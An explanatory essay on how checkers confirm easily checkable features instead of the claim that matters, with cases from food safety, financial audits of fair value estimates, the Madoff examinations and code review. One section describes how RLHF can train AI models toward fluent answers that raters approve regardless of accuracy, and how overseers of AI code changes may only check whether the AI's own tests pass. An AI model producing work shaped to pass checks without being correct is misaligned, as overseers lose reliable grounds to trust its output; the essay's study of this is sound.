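# When human checkers verify what is easy to check instead of the claim that matters

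## What it means to check the wrong thing

People use checks to decide whether to rely on something they cannot examine in full. A cook often judges whether a hamburger is safe to eat by cutting it open to see if the middle is brown, but its safety depends on how hot it got. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), an agency of the US Department of Agriculture, advises an internal temperature of 160°F (71°C), which kills the dangerous strain of *E. coli*. Colour is a poor guide to that temperature. FSIS's *Color of Cooked Ground Beef as It Relates to Doneness* reports that when the department's researchers cooked ground beef bought around the country, more than a quarter of the fresh patties turned brown before they reached 160°F. Some patties look well done at 131°F, and some lean beef stays pink well above the safe temperature.

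Three terms describe the cook's mistake, and they also apply to auditors, programmers and scientists. The *consequential claim* is the statement whose truth decides whether the work is safe or useful to rely on, which for the cook is that the patty got hot enough. A *checkable attribute* is a feature that a checker can confirm quickly and with little judgement, such as a brown middle. *Substitution* is treating a check of the attribute as if it were a check of the claim, often without noticing. In software, the consequential claim might be "this code does what was asked" and the checkable attribute "the tests pass".

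The cook correctly saw that the meat was brown but wrongly concluded that it was safe. An undercooked brown hamburger is an example of a *silent defect*, an error that passes every visible check. Substitution can also begin with someone other than the checker. Until June 1997, FSIS told consumers who did not use a thermometer to cook patties until the pink was gone, so a cook could follow the official advice exactly and still serve unsafe meat.

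### Attribute substitution

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick named this mental step *attribute substitution* in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), a chapter on intuitive judgement. In their account, a person sets out to judge one property of a thing, the target attribute, which is hard to assess. A related property, the heuristic attribute, comes to mind more easily, and the person uses an impression of it to answer the original question. Slower, more deliberate reasoning could catch the swap, but people check their intuitive answers only lightly.

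A survey of college students illustrates how people may answer one question in place of another. Fritz Strack and colleagues (1988) asked the students how happy they were with their lives in general and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers were barely correlated (0.12) when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first. The likely explanation is that the dating question made students think about their romantic lives, and that many then reported their feelings about romance as their overall happiness.

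More direct evidence comes from an experiment that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1973. They wrote a sketch of an invented graduate student, Tom W., who was orderly, rather dull and not much interested in other people. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. A third group estimated how many students each field had. Kahneman and Tversky had written the sketch to fit the smaller fields and told the psychology students that it was based on personality tests of doubtful value, so a sensible estimate of probability would have relied heavily on the size of each field. The psychology students in effect answered the question about resemblance instead. Their rankings matched the first group's almost perfectly, with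 a correlation of 0.98, and correlated negatively with the sizes of the fields (−0.63).

Training gives only limited protection. Kahneman and Frederick begin their chapter with a survey of 84 people at meetings of mathematical psychologists in 1969, including some who had written statistics textbooks. The respondents trusted small samples far too much, although most of them could have worked out the right answers with a quick calculation.

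People who answer an easier question than the one asked correct themselves when something in front of them exposes the mistake. Jonathan Alevy and colleagues asked traders to bid on sets of sports cards. Less experienced traders who saw only one set bid an average of $4.05 for a small set in good condition and $1.82 for a larger set with the same cards plus some in poor condition. They were apparently judging the typical card instead of the whole set. Traders who saw both sets side by side bid more for the larger one ($3.32 against $2.89). A checker who sees only a page of passing results, like a trader who saw only one set, has no comparison to expose the mistake.

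Applying this theory to oversight requires some caution, because Kahneman and Frederick were explaining quick judgements. An auditor or code reviewer may spend hours on a check, and the checkable attribute is then a finding that took work to reach. The theory best fits the final step from "everything I checked was fine" to "the work is fine", which can be quick and intuitive even after hours of checking.

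### Laziness, box-ticking and surrogation

Trying harder may not stop people from checking the wrong thing. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), tested whether larger rewards reduce errors by giving 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems that reliably produce them. Some students could earn $1.30 for good answers and others $130, more than a typical month's income for them. The students offered $130 took about 40% longer but hardly did better. In five of the six tasks, their error rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of the students offered $1.30, and across the tasks it stayed between 40% and 90%.

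One of those tasks, the Wason selection task, is itself about choosing what to check. The experimenter lays out four cards and states a rule of the form "if P, then Q", which the cards may or may not obey. Each card shows whether P holds on one side and whether Q holds on the other, and the participant can see only one side. The participant should turn over only the P card and the not-Q card, because only those could reveal a violation. People commonly leave the not-Q card alone and turn over the Q card, although nothing on its back could break the rule. They look for a case that agrees with the rule rather than one that violates it.

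Effort can matter. The large reward clearly helped on only one task, the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each invite a wrong answer. Some psychologists read low scores on that test as a sign of "cognitive miserliness", an unwillingness to think past the first idea. But *Slower is not always better*, a study of how long people take over the same test, gives miserliness only a limited role. Enke and colleagues suggest that on harder problems people lack the right way of looking at the problem, and spending more time looking at it the wrong way does not help. Telling checkers to be more careful may therefore lead them to spend longer checking the same attribute.

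The best-known puzzle in the test also complicates the phrase "without noticing". A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5. Andrew Meyer and Frederick ran 59 studies of this problem, and Nick Byrd highlights two of their findings in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*. Nearly half of the online participants stuck to 10 cents even after the researchers told them it was wrong, and people often know that they got 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. So they may notice every step they take and still miss that the subtraction answers a different question. Their confidence doesn't help much in spotting the error. In *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, people who got such puzzles wrong were as sure of themselves as people who got general-knowledge questions right,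 though those who solved the puzzles were surer still.

Deliberate box-ticking differs from substitution because the box-ticker knows that the question is still open. The paperwork looks the same in both cases, but one way to tell them apart is to ask the checker afterwards whether the claim that matters is true. An honest box-ticker will admit to not knowing and say that the form required only a signature, while someone who has substituted an easier check will sincerely say yes. Incentives can push people towards either, especially when they reward work with high *reviewability*, meaning that a second person can easily tell afterwards whether the checker did it well.

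Surrogation is more closely related to checking the wrong thing. The term comes from research on management accounting, where firms use measures to stand for goals they cannot measure directly. A firm that wants satisfied customers may track the score on a customer survey. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, use "surrogation" for what happens when managers start to act as though the measure were the goal. They based their prediction about when this would happen on Kahneman and Frederick's theory. In two experiments, they found the tendency stronger when managers' pay depended on a single measure of a goal than when it depended on several. A later study, *Surrogation*, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough, even when pay did not depend on it.

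Substitution leads a checker to believe something about a particular piece of work on evidence that does not support it, whereas surrogation changes the manager's aim, so that money and effort go into raising the survey score. Substitution can lead to surrogation, as when a team that has long read "the tests pass" as "the code works" begins to write code for the tests. Talking about the goal may not prevent this. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), the same three researchers found that managers who took part in choosing the strategy showed less surrogation, but that merely deliberating about it had no detectable effect.

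### When checking a proxy is sound

Checking a proxy is often reasonable. Temperature and colour are both proxies for whether a burger patty is safe to eat. A thermometer measures the heat at one point in the meat, not the bacteria, but it is a better check than colour because an undercooked patty will usually fail it. A *diagnostic check* is one whose result would probably differ if the consequential claim were false. To judge a check, one has to ask how often bad work passes it.

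Suppose a team receives 100 patches (proposed changes to a program), and 20 of them are wrong. Every correct patch passes the team's check. The table compares a check that 80% of wrong patches pass with one that only 10% of them pass.

| Check | Correct patches that pass | Wrong patches that pass | Chance that a passing patch is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 80 | 20 | 20 in 100, or 20% |
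| 80% of wrong patches pass | 80 | 16 | 16 in 96, or 16.7% |
| 10% of wrong patches pass | 80 | 2 | 2 in 82, or 2.4% |

With the weak check, a pass moves the chance of error from 20% to 16.7%, which should hardly change anyone's mind. With the strong one the chance falls to 2.4%. The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the share of patches that are wrong, *m* the share of wrong patches that pass and *c* the share of correct patches that pass, then

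chance that a passing patch is wrong = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*c*).

If wrong patches pass as often as correct ones (*m* = *c*), the formula returns *p*. A pass then gives the team no information about whether the patch is correct, however carefully somebody ran the check.

The weak check will probably look better to the team than it is. It stops four patches in every hundred, and all four are wrong, so the team sees it work each time it fails a patch. Another sixteen wrong patches pass, and the team may not hear of them for months, if ever. People rely on a check's pass results, which can be nearly worthless as evidence even when its fail results are completely trustworthy.

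Adding a second weak check helps only a little. If its misses are unrelated to those of the first, 64% of wrong patches pass both, and a patch that passes both has a 13.8% chance of being wrong. It would take about ten such checks to match the single strong one. If the second check misses the same patches as the first, as a second set of tests written from the same misunderstanding might, the chance of error stays at 16.7%. The chance of error also depends on how many patches are wrong to begin with. If half were wrong, a patch that passed the strong check would still have a 9.1% chance of being wrong, and one that passed the weak check would have a 44.4% chance.

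*m* is hard to measure because nobody knows which of the passing patches are wrong. One way to estimate it is to add mistakes on purpose, called *seeded errors*, and count how many the checkers find, though these may be easier or harder to spot than natural mistakes. *m* also depends on who produces the work and what they are trying to do. If a programmer keeps adjusting a patch until the tests pass, without working out why they failed, the programmer's wrong patches will pass more often than the average wrong patch.

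### Preference labels, reward models and scalable oversight

The same problem arises in training AI systems, where human judgements help shape the work that people will later have to check. A *rater* compares or scores AI outputs. In the simplest setup, the rater reads two answers to the same request and records which is better. This record is called a *preference label*. Raters look for shortcuts like anyone else. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, expect them to rely more on surface qualities such as fluency than on factual accuracy, which takes more effort to check.

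A *reward model* is trained on many preference labels to predict which outputs raters will favour. It uses those predictions to score new outputs, including ones that no person has read. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train another model to produce outputs that score well. If raters label fluent answers as better whether or not they are accurate, the reward model can learn to score fluency, and the training then pushes the other model towards fluent answers. In the patch example's terms, RLHF can raise *m*, the share of bad work that passes.

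*Scalable oversight* covers methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge reliably unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. In a small demonstration in the paper, people who answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it.

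Checkers often lack time more than understanding. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that a person could eventually understand almost any single action by an AI system, but the system takes far too many actions for anyone to study each one. On this view, scalable oversight aims to get better judgements from each hour of human attention, and whoever runs it has to decide how to divide a fixed amount of checking time among the actions. A discussion under the essay gives the example of an AI that submits a code change for review. To judge the change, the reviewer needs to understand what it was supposed to do, the relevant parts of the code and any tests the AI added. A reviewer with ten minutes may only have time to see whether those tests pass.

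## Financial auditors who test the arithmetic and leave the assumptions

Outside auditors examine companies' published accounts so that investors can decide whether to rely on the figures. An auditor can easily confirm some figures, such as by asking the bank how much cash the company holds or looking up the closing price of the shares it owns. An office building that nobody has recently tried to buy has no such price, so the company's managers estimate its value and the auditor judges their estimate. Whether the estimate is reasonable matters most, but it is easier to check that the managers' spreadsheet adds up and that its entries match the documents behind them.

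*Fair value* is the price an asset would fetch in an orderly sale on the date of the accounts. US rules sort the inputs to a fair value into three levels. Level 1 covers quoted prices for identical assets, and Level 2 covers other market data, such as the prices of similar assets. Level 3 covers inputs that can't be observed in a market, so managers have to supply them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of companies listed in the United States and inspects their work. Its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) describes Level 3 assets as the hardest to value.

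### From a rent forecast to a value

The usual tool for a rental building is a *discounted cash flow* model. Managers forecast the rent left after costs for the next few years and the price for which the company could then sell the building. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so the model shrinks each amount according to how long the owner must wait for it. With a five-year forecast,

value = *C*₁/(1 + *r*) + *C*₂/(1 + *r*)² + … + *C*₅/(1 + *r*)⁵ + *S*/(1 + *r*)⁵.

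Here *C*₁ to *C*₅ are the five years' rents after costs, *S* is the sale price at the end of year five, and *r* is the discount rate, the yearly return a buyer would demand. The sale price is also a forecast. If the next owner can expect rent to keep growing at a yearly rate *g*, a common formula is *S* = *C*₆/(*r* − *g*).

Suppose a building will earn $636,000 after costs next year, managers expect this to grow by 2% a year, and buyers want an 8% return.

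| Source of cash | Expected amount | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Rent, year 1 | $636,000 | $588,889 |
| Rent, year 2 | $648,720 | $556,173 |
| Rent, year 3 | $661,694 | $525,274 |
| Rent, year 4 | $674,928 | $496,092 |
| Rent, year 5 | $688,427 | $468,532 |
| Sale, end of year 5 | $11,703,257 | $7,965,040 |
| Total | | $10,600,000 |

Three-quarters of the value comes from the sale, and the sale price depends on rents from year six onwards. The example is invented, but its total matches that of a case Maksymov, Nelson and Kinney adapted from a large accounting firm's training materials for *Effects of Procedure Frame, Procedure Verifiability, and Audit Efficiency Pressure* (2012). There, errors adding up to $250,000 were *material*, meaning large enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts. The next table compares errors in the spreadsheet with changes to its assumptions.

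| Change to the model | New value | Difference | Does recalculation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits swapped in year 4's rent ($647,928) | $10.58 million | −$0.02 million | Yes |
| Year 4's rent left out | $10.10 million | −$0.50 million | Yes |
| Discount rate of 7.5% instead of 8% | $11.56 million | +$0.96 million | No |
| Rent growth of 2.5% instead of 2% | $11.56 million | +$0.96 million | No |
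| Rent growth of 3% instead of 2% | $12.72 million | +$2.12 million | No |

Arithmetic slips can be serious, and a misplaced zero in the sale price would outweigh everything in the table, but an auditor who recalculates the sheet will find them. Recalculating the version with 3% growth will give $12.72 million every time. This doesn't test the growth rate, because a sheet with a bad rate passes as often as a sheet with a good one.

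Raising the growth rate from 2% to 2.14% is enough to move the value by more than $250,000, and nobody can forecast rents that precisely. Real estimates have the same problem. Christensen, Glover and Wood (2012), as summarised in *Management Engaged vs. Employed Valuation Specialist*, found that the uncertainty in some estimates reported by public companies was many times the material amount. The auditor therefore cannot confirm the figure, and can at most establish whether the assumptions are defensible and whether managers have leaned towards the answer they wanted.

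### Verifying the model instead of judging the estimate

Under auditing standards, an auditor can check an estimate in three ways. The auditor can test how managers arrived at their number, or make a separate estimate and compare the two. Sometimes the auditor can also use later evidence, such as the price the company gets for a building it sells a few weeks after the date of the accounts.

Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about how they handled such estimates. The auditors overwhelmingly chose to test the details of management's own number, confirming each element rather than asking whether the whole was believable. For the office building, that might mean matching the first year's rent to the leases and the growth rate to a consultant's forecast, then recalculating the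 total. Each piece would pass, and the auditor might never ask why rents should grow by 3% in a district where offices stand empty. The interviewees themselves said that auditors had missed conflicts between an estimate and the company's other data or conditions outside the company, and had relied too heavily on valuation specialists to identify and challenge the important assumptions.

Attribute substitution could explain some of this, but Griffith and colleagues attributed it mainly to institutions. Both auditing standards and the firms' own policies emphasised verifying management's model. The firms had also divided the knowledge needed for the job, so that the auditor knew the company while a specialist knew valuation. Tracing and recalculating is a good way to audit a payroll, but on their account firms had extended procedures that worked well for accounts with little uncertainty to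 accounts with a great deal. Regulators' inspections reinforced the habit, and firms were reluctant to give up an accepted method until someone showed them a clearly better one. An auditor acting in good faith could therefore follow the firm's method exactly and never evaluate the estimate. Interviews are better evidence of how auditors describe their work than of how many bad estimates they miss, and 24 people is a small group, though the problems they named match what inspectors have reported.

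The auditor's job is also harder because auditors see managers' assumptions before forming a view of their own. Maksymov and colleagues review experiments in which auditors who had seen a client's assumptions struggled to think of alternatives. An auditor who starts from 3% growth will tend to ask whether 3% can be justified, and most growth rates near that can be.

### How wording changes the audit plan

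*Budgeting audit time* (Maksymov and colleagues, 2018) examined what makes auditors plan more or less work on an estimate. The participants were 49 audit managers from two of the "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), with more than ten years' experience on average. Each manager read about a $10.6 million rental property and decided how many hours a less senior auditor should spend on each of 15 steps.

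The researchers varied the wording of the steps. About half the managers saw the usual positive form, in which the auditor assesses whether the valuation method and assumptions "are appropriate". The others saw the same steps with "not" added. All the managers drew up a budget under little time pressure, then revised it after the partner in charge asked for cuts.

The managers also rated how well a reviewer could tell whether someone had done each step well, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Matching the value to the financial statements scored 6.8, and recalculating the future sale price scored 6.5. Judging whether the value reflected what market participants would pay scored lowest, at 4.5, and deciding whether the model included every significant assumption scored 4.7. The managers therefore saw the steps closest to the claim that matters as the hardest to review.

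| Average hours per step | Positive wording | Negative wording | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reviewable steps | 1.76 | 2.02 | 0.26 (15%) |
| Less reviewable steps | 2.31 | 3.06 | 0.75 (32%) |
| All steps | 2.03 | 2.50 | 0.47 (23%) |

Negative wording added about three times as many hours to the less reviewable steps as to the more reviewable ones, and the proportional increase was about twice as large. This is probably because people look for evidence that fits the question they are asked. An auditor who asks whether assumptions are appropriate looks for support and can stop after finding some, while one who asks whether they are not appropriate looks for problems, and a subjective step leaves more room to keep looking. Recalculation leaves no such room, and the hours for recalculating the sale price hardly changed (1.25 against 1.27 without time pressure).

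The average budget for the whole list of steps ranged from 26.25 hours, with positive wording and heavy time pressure, to 41.55 hours, with negative wording and light pressure. Wording accounts for only part of that gap, because the partner's request for cuts also lowered the budgets. The experiment does not establish which budget is right, since 26.25 hours may be plenty or 41.55 too few. The managers only planned an audit, so it is unknown whether the extra hours would have exposed a bad assumption. There is some reason to doubt it, because the Nairobi students who worked longer for a large reward hardly did better.

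The managers gave the less reviewable steps more hours than the others under every condition, and time pressure did not cut those hours disproportionately, although the researchers had predicted it would. The effect of wording varied from step to step. Without time pressure, the hours for reviewing the method and assumptions rose from 3.89 to 5.42, but the hours for checking that the model included every significant assumption fell from 3.84 to 3.11. With only about 25 managers in each group, the averages across many steps are more reliable than the figures for any one step.

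The managers were mostly unaware that the wording affected them. Twenty-seven said it would make no difference to their plans, but their budgets showed the same pattern as everyone else's. Of the 22 who thought it would matter, 11 expected the positive wording to need more work and 5 expected the negative wording to. The managers were also about as confident in the audit after cutting its hours as before. After planning without time pressure, they estimated an average 73% chance that the accounts would be free of material error, and after cutting their budgets they estimated 71%.

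Maksymov and colleagues suggest that firms could use the effect by wording their audit steps negatively. The official wording remains positive. In *Audit Focus*, a May 2025 guidance note, PCAOB staff remind auditors to evaluate the "reasonableness" of significant assumptions, individually and in combination.

### Evidence full of numbers, and the order of work

The evidence a client provides can make it easier for auditors to check the simple parts of an estimate instead of the important ones. Joe, Vandervelde and Wu (2017), in *Use of high quantification evidence in fair value audits*, varied how much of a client's evidence was numerical and how risky the client's control environment was. When both were high, auditors planned to spend a smaller share of their effort on the subjective inputs, even though managers' discretion deserved the closest look in those audits. An auditor can trace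 and recompute many items on a page of figures, but has to assess the argument in a written explanation of why rents should rise.

Joe and colleagues also tested a remedy that regulators often use. They showed auditors an official practice alert reminding them to put more effort into the inputs that managers could most easily bias. The auditors increased their total effort but still gave subjective inputs a smaller share of it. The alert may still have helped, since the same share of a longer audit means more hours on those inputs. The researchers conclude that managers with something to hide could draw auditors away from the assumptions by supplying plenty of numerical evidence.

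Which task an auditor does first also matters. Robert Mocadlo studied this for a doctorate at Emory University. *How Do Auditors Order Their Tasks* (Mocadlo, 2016) defines an objective task as one that the auditor either gets right or gets wrong, such as matching a subtotal to the ledger. On a subjective task, an auditor can follow the instructions literally without achieving their purpose. For example, an auditor asked to form an expectation of this year's estimate can simply copy last year's figure. The file will show a completed step, and a reviewer will have trouble proving that the auditor should have thought harder.

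Mocadlo gave experienced auditors two tasks and a single time limit for both. The objective task was to check that the client had recorded its sales correctly, and the subjective one was to test an estimate against the auditor's own expectation. The auditors tended to choose the objective task first. Among those who did, a tighter limit worsened the subjective work but did not affect the objective work. Among those who began with the subjective task, it reduced quality about equally on both. Telling auditors that the subjective task concerned a high-risk account changed neither the order nor the quality of their work. The pattern fits an economic theory of how people divide effort across several tasks when others can measure only some of them. However, the auditors chose their own order, so those who started with the harder, subjective task may have differed in other ways. Showing that starting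 with the subjective task protects its quality would require an experiment that assigned the order at random.

Mocadlo gives WorldCom as an example of an auditor basing its expectations on past years. The American telecommunications company fraudulently recorded the cost of its lines as an investment instead of an expense, which kept its line expenses in their usual proportion to revenue. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, could compare that ratio with earlier years and see nothing odd. According to Mocadlo, relying on such comparisons contributed to Andersen's failure to detect the fraud.

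### Expertise, mindset and a client's good record

If specialists hold much of the knowledge, teaching auditors more about valuation might help. *Management Engaged vs. Employed Valuation Specialist* offers some support. It compared auditors with more and less experience of fair values, who were told that the client's valuation came either from an outside specialist the client had hired or from one on its staff. When the specialist was an outsider, the more expert auditors planned a larger percentage of procedures that called for judgement rather than merely confirmed the client's work. The less expert auditors were also more easily swayed by where the valuation came from. However, the researchers could not assign expertise at random, and auditors who build a career in valuation may already be more inclined to question assumptions.

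A change of mindset may help auditors who are not experts. In an experiment published in 2015 as *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, Griffith, Hammersley, Kadous and Donald Young prompted some auditors to adopt a deliberative mindset. This is the open-minded state in which people weigh whether to do something, rather than plan how to do it. Those auditors were better at recognising an unreasonable estimate. Unlike a reminder to work harder, the prompt was meant to change how the auditors used the information they already had.

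Experience with a particular client can have the opposite effect. Auditing standards require auditors to compare a client's past estimates with what later happened, because repeated optimistic errors suggest bias. In *The Impact of Prior Estimate Accuracy and Evidence Strength on Auditors' Scrutiny*, Bhattacharjee, Moreno and Wright asked whether a good record also affects judgements it should not. They had 63 audit seniors evaluate a client's new Level 3 investment, whose value depended on a discount rate. The client defended its aggressive rate by citing companies it presented as similar, though some were not very similar. Some auditors were told that the client's earlier estimates, for unrelated investments, had needed no material correction, while others were told that those estimates had needed correction.

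Auditors who heard about the good record planned less scrutiny of the client's inputs, as the standards intend. But they also rated the same comparison companies as more reasonable and accepted a more aggressive discount rate than auditors who heard about the poor record. They rated a very dissimilar company about as highly as a somewhat dissimilar one, while the other group distinguished between the two. The client's past accuracy had become another thing auditors could check in place of the current assumptions. In the office building example, cutting the discount rate by half a percentage point adds almost $1 million to the valuation, regardless of how accurate the client was in earlier years.

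Bhattacharjee and colleagues had first asked ten audit partners, who all said that the client's record would not change their view of the comparison companies. Their answers support treating the seniors' ratings as a mistake. They are weaker evidence that partners would avoid the mistake themselves, because the partners judged the companies before hearing about the record, while the seniors knew about it from the start.

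### What inspectors find

The evidence so far comes mostly from interviews and experiments, but PCAOB inspectors review real audits, and they have been concerned about estimates for years. Mocadlo cites a count by Griffith and colleagues that found 68.6% of the deficiencies in the 2007 and 2008 inspection reports involved subjective tasks such as auditing fair values and other estimates. That share is high partly because inspectors concentrate on complex and risky areas. In a 2019 notice about its rewritten standard on estimates, the PCAOB warned that auditors might anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it.

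The new standard did not end the problem. In the 2024 inspections, PCAOB staff found that auditors had failed to test estimates properly in many kinds of account, including revenue, acquired businesses and loan losses. In some audits of long-lived assets and goodwill, the auditors had evaluated the significant assumptions only by reading the company's own memorandums. The PCAOB added in May 2025 that some auditors had not identified which assumptions were significant, a step they need to take before they can decide where to focus their testing.

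The largest firms' results look much better in the most recent inspections, from 2025. The board uses the category Part I.A for audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence to support the opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the share of such audits at the Big Four fell to 8%, from 20% a year earlier and 26% the year before that. Two other large firms remained well above 8%.

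| Firm | Audits inspected in 2025 | Part I.A rate, 2024 | Part I.A rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 64 | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 64 | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 64 | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 64 | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 27 | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 29 | 60% | 34% |

Inadequate testing of estimates was among the most common failings at both BDO and Grant Thornton. At BDO, the PCAOB (2026) found the deficiencies mainly in revenue, goodwill and long-lived assets. Estimates for goodwill and long-lived assets often depend on forecasts like the one for the office building.

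These percentages do not describe the average audit, because inspectors choose most audits for their risk. In the 2024 inspections, PCAOB staff expected to report Part I.A failures in about 37% of the audits picked for risk but only 19% of those picked at random. A failing also does not mean that the accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, notes that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six firms in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. That is reassuring about plain errors but less so about assumptions. A growth rate that proves too high may have been an honest forecast, and companies do not restate their accounts merely because a forecast turned out badly.

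EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) suggests that inspectors may instead have become more lenient. By the post's calculation, the odds of the latest fall in the Big Four's deficiency rate happening by chance were about 1 in 14,000, and the trend since 2022 pointed to a rate of about 17%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can challenge draft findings in private before the board publishes them. The post calls its explanation speculative, and no public evidence settles the question. The rate can fall because auditors do better work or because inspectors report fewer of the problems they see, so investors who read 8% as proof of better audits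 are relying on inspections that may have become easier to pass.

### The Madoff examinations

An auditor has to judge the assumptions behind an office building's valuation because nobody can look up its true value. But government examiners could have checked whether Bernard Madoff's trades took place. Madoff, a New York financier, reported steady profits to clients from fictitious trades in shares and options, and paid clients who withdrew money with the deposits of others. The scheme collapsed in December 2008. In August 2009 the SEC's Inspector General, David Kotz, published a long report on why the agency had missed it despite several examinations and six substantive complaints since 1992.

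Some of the complaints raised doubts about whether Madoff's returns could be real. Yet the examiners who looked into his business in 2004 and 2005 concentrated on *front-running*, which is trading ahead of customers' orders to profit from the price changes those orders cause. An official told Kotz's investigators that front-running was the team's area of expertise. It was a legitimate concern, and examiners could check for it in the records Madoff gave them. But in doing so, they assumed that the trades in those records had happened.

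To test that assumption, the examiners needed records from someone other than Madoff. One team drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, for independent trading data, but never sent it, saying the data would take too long to review. In 2006 Madoff gave SEC enforcement staff the number of the firm's account at the Depository Trust Company, which records holdings of most US shares. Its records would have shown that the firm held far fewer shares than it claimed. Madoff later told Kotz that he then expected the staff to call the depository on Monday morning and expose the fraud. The staff did not use the account number to verify the trades, and the scheme ran for another two and a half years.

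## Code reviewers who comment on readability more than behaviour

Like Madoff's examiners, code reviewers may need evidence that isn't in front of them. Their tools show the lines someone wants to change, but the effect of those lines often depends on code elsewhere in the program.

In a *code review*, a programmer other than the author reads a proposed change to a shared program and either accepts it or returns it with comments. The author revises a returned change until the reviewer is satisfied. On many platforms the author submits the change as a *pull request*, and the reviewer reads it as a *diff*, which shows the lines removed and added, usually with a few unchanged lines around them.

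Suppose a function in an online shop's program looks up a customer's discount, and a patch makes it return no value, instead of zero, for customers who have no discount. The reviewer can see from the diff that a variable has an unhelpful name and a line is indented wrongly. But to learn whether the change is safe, the reviewer has to find every other part of the program that uses the function. If the checkout page, which isn't in the diff, subtracts the discount from the price, it may now crash for most customers.

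Reviewers' comments are much more likely to be useful when they know the surrounding code. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford report in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* that programmers at Microsoft found only 33% of comments on their code useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the program. By the reviewer's third review of the same code, the figure was about 67%.

### What reviewers comment on

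*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. About 75% of them affected how easily a later programmer could understand or modify the code, but not what the software visibly did. The study counted as a defect anything that the review team agreed fell short of good quality.

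Later counts gave similar results. At Microsoft, Czerwonka and colleagues found that only about 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned long-term maintainability. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (2014), Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues classified more than 1,400 code changes made during review, rather than reviewers' comments, in two projects. They again found about three maintainability changes for every functional one.

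*Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) examined 28,127 reviews at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and concluded that 54% had missed bugs. The researchers took the lines that each later fix removed and attributed the bug to the earlier change that had last touched those lines. But Mozilla's tracker did not separate bug reports from requests for new features, so the researchers treated every change as a fix. Sound code could therefore be counted as buggy if it was later rewritten to add a feature.

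*RippleGUItester* (2026), a paper on automated testing, reports a much lower figure using a different method, based on Mozilla's records of which change caused which bug. Of 97,347 Firefox changes merged between 2019 and the start of 2025, 12.2% introduced bugs. This is an underestimate, because some bugs stay hidden and others are never linked to their cause. Both figures estimate how often an approved change is wrong, but we can't calculate *m*, the share of wrong changes that reviewers approve, from either one because they leave out the bugs that reviewers caught.

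### Few comments about bugs, or few bugs to find

Reviewers who comment mostly on readability may still have checked whether the code works, because their comments record only what they found. A reviewer might spend an hour tracing a discount function through the checkout code, find nothing wrong, and leave a single comment about a variable name. Programmers also often test their code before asking for a review, which removes functional bugs but not bad names.

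Readability also matters in itself. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment by Bandi and colleagues with two systems that did the same job. Programmers took 28% longer to add features to the poorly structured system and 36% longer to fix its errors. If a team will maintain software for ten years, the claim that the next programmer can understand the code may be consequential, and tests cannot check it.

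Review also seems to reduce bugs. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites a finding by Bavota and Russo that unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs as reviewed ones. Reviewed and unreviewed changes may differ in other ways, but the finding suggests that reviewers do more than tidy code.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers check readability in place of behaviour. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) describes a survey in which practitioners ranked comments on functional defects among the most useful, and comments on documentation and layout as less useful. It also cites work by Thongtanunam and colleagues, who found that even reviews of defective files tended to discuss maintainability more than function. A lack of bugs cannot explain the pattern in those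 files. Still, comment counts cannot show what reviewers believed when they approved the code.

Data from Meta also provide some evidence against this pattern. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 2,000 human review comments by theme. Correctness and reliability accounted for 44.4%, compared with 19.2% for code quality and maintainability and 19.1% for security.

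| Study | What the researchers counted | Share about function or correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and Lassenius | Every problem the review team agreed on | 25% |
| Czerwonka and colleagues | Review comments at Microsoft | About 15% |
| Beller and colleagues | Changes made during review in two open-source projects | About 25% |
| Maddila and colleagues | Comments at Meta that led to a change in the code | 44.4% |

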